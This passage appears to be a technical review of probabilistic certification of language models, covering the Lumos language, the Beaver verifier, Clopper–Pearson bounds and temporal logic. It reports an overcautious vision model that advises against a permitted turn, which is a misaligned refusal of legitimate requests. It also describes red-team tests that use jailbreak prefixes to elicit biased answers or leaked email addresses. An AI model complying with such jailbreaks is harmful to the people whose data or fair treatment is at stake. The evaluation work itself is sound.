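- J_label is a judge, an outside function that returns a number. This one returns 1 if the response names the expected label. Other judges are classifiers or language models themselves.
- "estimateProb" sets the permitted error probability (0.05, for 95% confidence), the number of runs and the statistical method. "toEstimate" passes on the result of each run.

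Another construct, tool-call, sends a prompt to outside software, for example to turn a description into an image. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest it could also rewrite a prompt into fluent sentences with the same meaning. But Lumos checks only that the tool returns an object of the right type. If the tool turns praise into a complaint and the classifier labels it correctly, the program counts that answer as a failure.

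A program can contain conditions and loops, so it can count edits to enforce a budget or reject a sentence that fails a grammar check. Conditions on the whole sentence are awkward for a checker that has to enclose S(x), but Lumos only has to sample from that set.

### Independent runs

Lumos runs the lines between "estimateProb" and "toEstimate" n times, starting each run from the same program state. Only the position of the random number generator carries over from one run to the next, so that the runs differ. The n results are therefore independent and have the same distribution, as the statistical methods require. Later choices within a run may depend on earlier ones; for instance, a program can draw a second question from the neighbours of the first.

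Outside tools could break both conditions, so Chaudhary and colleagues require them to be stateless and immutable. A stateless tool keeps no memory between runs, so a language model that acts as a judge, for example, must start a new session each time. If a paraphrasing tool stored its first answer and returned it in all 50 runs, Lumos would count the identical results as independent evidence. With no failures, it would report a failure rate of at most 7.1%, although one independent run without a failure supports an upper bound of only 97.5%.

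Immutability means that the same input always leads to the same distribution of outputs. A classifier with fixed weights meets this condition. If a provider updates a commercial model during the test, the condition fails and the interval describes a mixture of two models. Lumos cannot check whether an outside service meets either condition, so the user has to make sure that both hold.

### What fifty runs can establish

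The Clopper–Pearson interval turns a count of failures into bounds on the true failure rate. For 95% confidence, the upper bound is the rate at which observing that many failures or fewer has a probability of 2.5%, and the lower bound is the rate at which observing that many or more has the same probability. The method is conservative, so the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

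If none of 50 runs fails, the upper bound p satisfies

(1 − p)^50 = 0.025,

which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or about 7.1%. The lower bound is zero. An upper bound of 1% takes 368 runs without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,700. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the method for rare events because of that zero. If harmful responses exist but none turns up in the sample, the interval gives no evidence of them.

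Now take the film sentence with 469 permitted versions, and suppose that the classifier always fails on one of them and never on the others. If all versions are equally likely, 50 draws miss the bad one with probability

(468/469)^50 ≈ 0.90.

Nine times out of ten, the program reports a failure rate of at most 7.1%. That bound is correct, since the true rate is 0.2%, but the classifier is not robust on the sentence because it fails on one version. The same bound would also hold if 33 versions were bad. The program would need 1,404 draws to have a 95% chance of finding the one bad version, while running the classifier once on each of the 469 versions is certain to find it.

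Sampling is more useful for sets too large to enumerate, because the number of runs needed for a given bound does not depend on the size of the set. Fifty runs without a failure give the same 7.1% upper bound on the failure rate for the 20 billion versions of the 300-character news item, so up to 1.4 billion of them could still fail. Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but its certificates cover every string within a radius.

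### Specifications from earlier work

Chaudhary and colleagues first rewrote properties from earlier studies as Lumos programs. One program uses a graph whose nodes are harmful questions and whose edges join questions with similar meanings. It draws three connected questions, asks them in one conversation, and counts a success if a judge finds all three responses safe. A variant chooses each follow-up question based on whether the model complied with the previous one. Another program draws a drug, a disease it treats and a disease for which it is dangerous, and asks the model to pick that drug from four options.

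The remaining property concerns counterfactual bias, meaning a difference between responses to prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The Lumos version prompts the model to complete a sentence for a male engineer and then for a female engineer, with the same random prefix before both prompts. The prefix mixes the sentences of a jailbreak (text written to get past a model's safety training) with instructions such as "Never include warnings." A judge then compares the two responses.

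In the bias paper, Chaudhary and colleagues define the certified quantity as

Pr [D(L(P1), …, L(Ps)) = 0],

where P1, …, Ps is a randomly drawn set of such prompts, L is the language model, and the detector D returns 0 if it finds no bias. The definition leaves out prompts for which the group should affect the answer, such as a question about preparing to become a parent. Besides mixed jailbreaks, they tried prefixes of random tokens and small random changes to a jailbreak's embeddings. They report that several of these prefixes easily drew biased responses from leading models, and that larger models were not consistently fairer.

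Each result compares several runs of the model, as in the k-safety properties of Christakis and colleagues. Their language, Nomos, counts violations, while the bias certificate also gives an interval for how often they occur. The Lumos paper reports no new failure rates for the rewritten properties. It refers to the original studies and describes their results as consistent with the Lumos programs.

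### Failure rates on driving scenes

Chaudhary and colleagues put the language to a new use by testing two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, each with seven billion parameters. A program samples the elements of a road scene, a simulator produces the picture, and the judge compares the answer with "yes" or "no". The table gives 95% intervals for the failure rate.

| Question | Model | Clear weather (%) | Heavy rain (%) |
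|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 4–11 | 38–50 |
| Same | Qwen2-VL | 12–22 | 90–97 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 70–81 | 29–42 |
| Same | Qwen2-VL | 39–51 | 10–21 |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 27–42 | 37–52 |
| Same | Qwen2-VL | 12–24 | 9–19 |

The paper says that each interval is based on 200 runs, but it gives Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns in clear weather as 83.2%, which would be 166.4 correct answers out of 200. A sample of 250 would fit, with 208 correct answers.

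The paper's summary questionably calls the failures on right turns in rain unsafe. The correct answer there is always "yes", so a failure means that the model advised against a turn it could have made. In the printed example, Qwen2-VL gives poor visibility as its reason, and the paper's discussion calls the model overly cautious. Llava's failures to notice a barrier are much clearer safety problems.

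None of the experiments tests a text classifier. The medical questions come closest, since the model reads a text and chooses one of four answers. The driving questions require a yes or no answer about an image. The conversation and bias tests evaluate free text, and the bias test uses a text classifier to do so.

### Programs written by a language model

Chaudhary and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write six of the programs from English descriptions. They call the task zero-shot because the model saw no worked examples, but they had tuned the general instructions on one of the six specifications, and they revised the descriptions up to three times. They compared the programs with their own by hand and judged all six correct. The programs had half as many lines as Python versions by the same model.

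At least one of the printed programs, the medical one, appears to be wrong. It finds drugs by looking for nodes whose first piece of text is "drug", then prints that same piece of text as the answer option for each chosen node. All four options would read "drug" and the model could only guess, but Lumos would still return a valid interval for the question.

The adaptive conversation program fails in a case that its English description doesn't cover. The description requires that if the model complies with a question, the next question must be closer to the harmful goal. When the program starts with the closest question and the model complies, no closer question is left, and "sample" stops with an error.

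### Bounding the response to one prompt

A language model's response is random, as is the prompt, and a single sample gives little information about rare responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response to one prompt satisfies a property. Its verifier, Beaver, runs the network to get the exact probability of each possible next token, rather than bounding the network's operations, and explores the responses in order of probability.

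Suppose the correct answer for a review is "negative". The first run of the network gives "negative" a probability of 0.6, "positive" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. More tokens could still follow any of these, so the bounds on the probability of a correct response are [0, 1].

1. Beaver extends the most probable beginning. After "negative", the response ends with probability 0.9, so the complete answer "negative" has a probability of 0.54. The bounds become [0.54, 1].
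2. After "positive", the response ends with probability 0.8. This wrong answer has a probability of 0.24, and the bounds become [0.54, 0.76].

The remaining gap of 0.22 is the total probability of the responses Beaver has not yet resolved. The bounds hold whenever the user stops. To resolve every sequence with a probability above a chosen tolerance, Beaver needs no more runs than any other method that extends one beginning per run.

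Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for toxic text, insecure program code and leaked email addresses, with 300 prompts for each. They call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9. On toxic text, the verifier Beaver proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier that drew random responses, and it needed less than a quarter as many network runs. On code, it proved only 1.2 times as many prompts risky, and 46% of the cases remained undecided.

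They also applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of risky prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email distribution are risky for each of the five models. (The paper's introduction extends this figure to all three tasks, but its results put the lower bound for toxic text at 14% for one model.)

Beaver needs next-token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It also slows down as responses get longer. A prompted classifier that answers in one word should be an easy case, though the experiments do not test one. For a small S(x), a user could run Beaver on every string and prove that the probability of a correct answer is at least 0.9 on each. At the reported speed of 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, the 469 versions of the film sentence would take about 40 minutes. The specification would then hold "for all" strings again, with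 probability describing only the model's own randomness.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to run Beaver on random prompts. Each of ten specifications combined one request for an email address with 50 random jailbreak prefixes. Lumos averaged Beaver's bounds over the prompts and widened them to allow for sampling error. The bounds on the probability of a response without private data averaged [0.39, 0.90] for a small Llama model and [0.52, 0.76] for a small Qwen model.

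Much of this width comes from the small sample. With 50 prompts, the method adds a margin of at least 0.209 on each side, even if all 50 results are identical. On three of the ten requests, Qwen's interval was [0, 0.209], which is the margin alone. Beaver had found that practically every response leaked. The three intervals were the same without the jailbreak prefixes, so the jailbreaks did not cause them.

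A test with one sampled response per prompt gave a much better result, [0.94, 0.99] for both models. The paper attributes the difference to the models' default settings for generating text, which exclude some possible responses. But this explanation does not fit the three requests on which nearly all of Qwen's responses leaked, since the sampled responses should also have leaked. The two tests may have used different criteria for a leak.

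### Objections and replies

The result depends on the distribution the user chooses. Suppose a program for the film sentence first draws the number of deletions (0, 1 or 2) and the number of synonyms (0, 1 or 2), each with equal probability, and then draws the positions and words. The original sentence then has probability 1/9, while each version with two deletions and two synonyms has probability 1/1458. If one of those versions is the bad one, 50 draws miss it 97% of the time instead of 90%. Both programs have the same S(x), and neither distribution is obviously right.

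Chaudhary and colleagues treat the distribution as part of the specification, and the user supplies it along with the bias detector. Lumos puts the weights in a separate function, so a critic can change them and rerun the same program. This makes the choice of distribution visible but does not justify it. An interval for typos drawn at random is weak evidence about the typos people make unless someone has checked that the two are similar.

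The judge may also be wrong, and the interval does not allow for that. If 1% of responses are bad, and the judge misses a tenth of these and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, the measured failure rate is about 2.9%. More runs narrow the interval around 2.9%, so it eventually excludes the true rate of 1%. Chaudhary and colleagues reply that building perfect judges for subjective properties is an open problem separate from the design of the language, and that users can replace a judge when a better one appears. Wadhwa and colleagues add that ordinary benchmarks depend on the same judges. Both replies are fair, but neither makes a certified rate more accurate than its judge. Judging errors are less likely in text classification, where a one-word answer is compared with a known label.

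The strongest objection to using probabilistic specifications for robustness is that an adversary chooses inputs deliberately instead of sampling them from a distribution. In the bias paper, Chaudhary and colleagues state that their specifications describe average behaviour, not the worst case. They argue that an attack shows only that some bad input exists, without measuring how common such inputs are. Their distributions also include known jailbreaks and variations on them.

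That defence works for a classifier whose users make accidental typos, but not for an abuse filter, whose opponents can try different versions until one gets through and then reuse it. For the film sentence, they would need at most 469 attempts, however small the certified failure rate.

### Temporal logic

Other recent proposals for language models build on linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) proposes it for describing the desired behaviour of models whose weights are hidden, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the main specification language for agents' plans.

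For a single call to a text classifier, the operators for time add nothing. They become useful for a system that moderates a whole conversation. Let s mean "someone sends message m" and f mean "the system flags message m". With G for "now and at every later step", the formula

G(f → G(s → f))

requires that once the system has flagged m, it flags m every time someone sends it again. Such a formula determines whether a given conversation is acceptable. It does not say which conversations or rewordings to try, so a tester still needs a set of rules or a sampling program to supply them.

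Both papers expect people to state requirements in English and have software translate them into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists several translators, including one that matches instructions to ready-made patterns and another that asks the user about ambiguous wording, but describes the gap between the English and the formula as unresolved. In the moderation example, a request to "flag repeated threats" does not specify whether a threat with one letter changed counts as a repeat.
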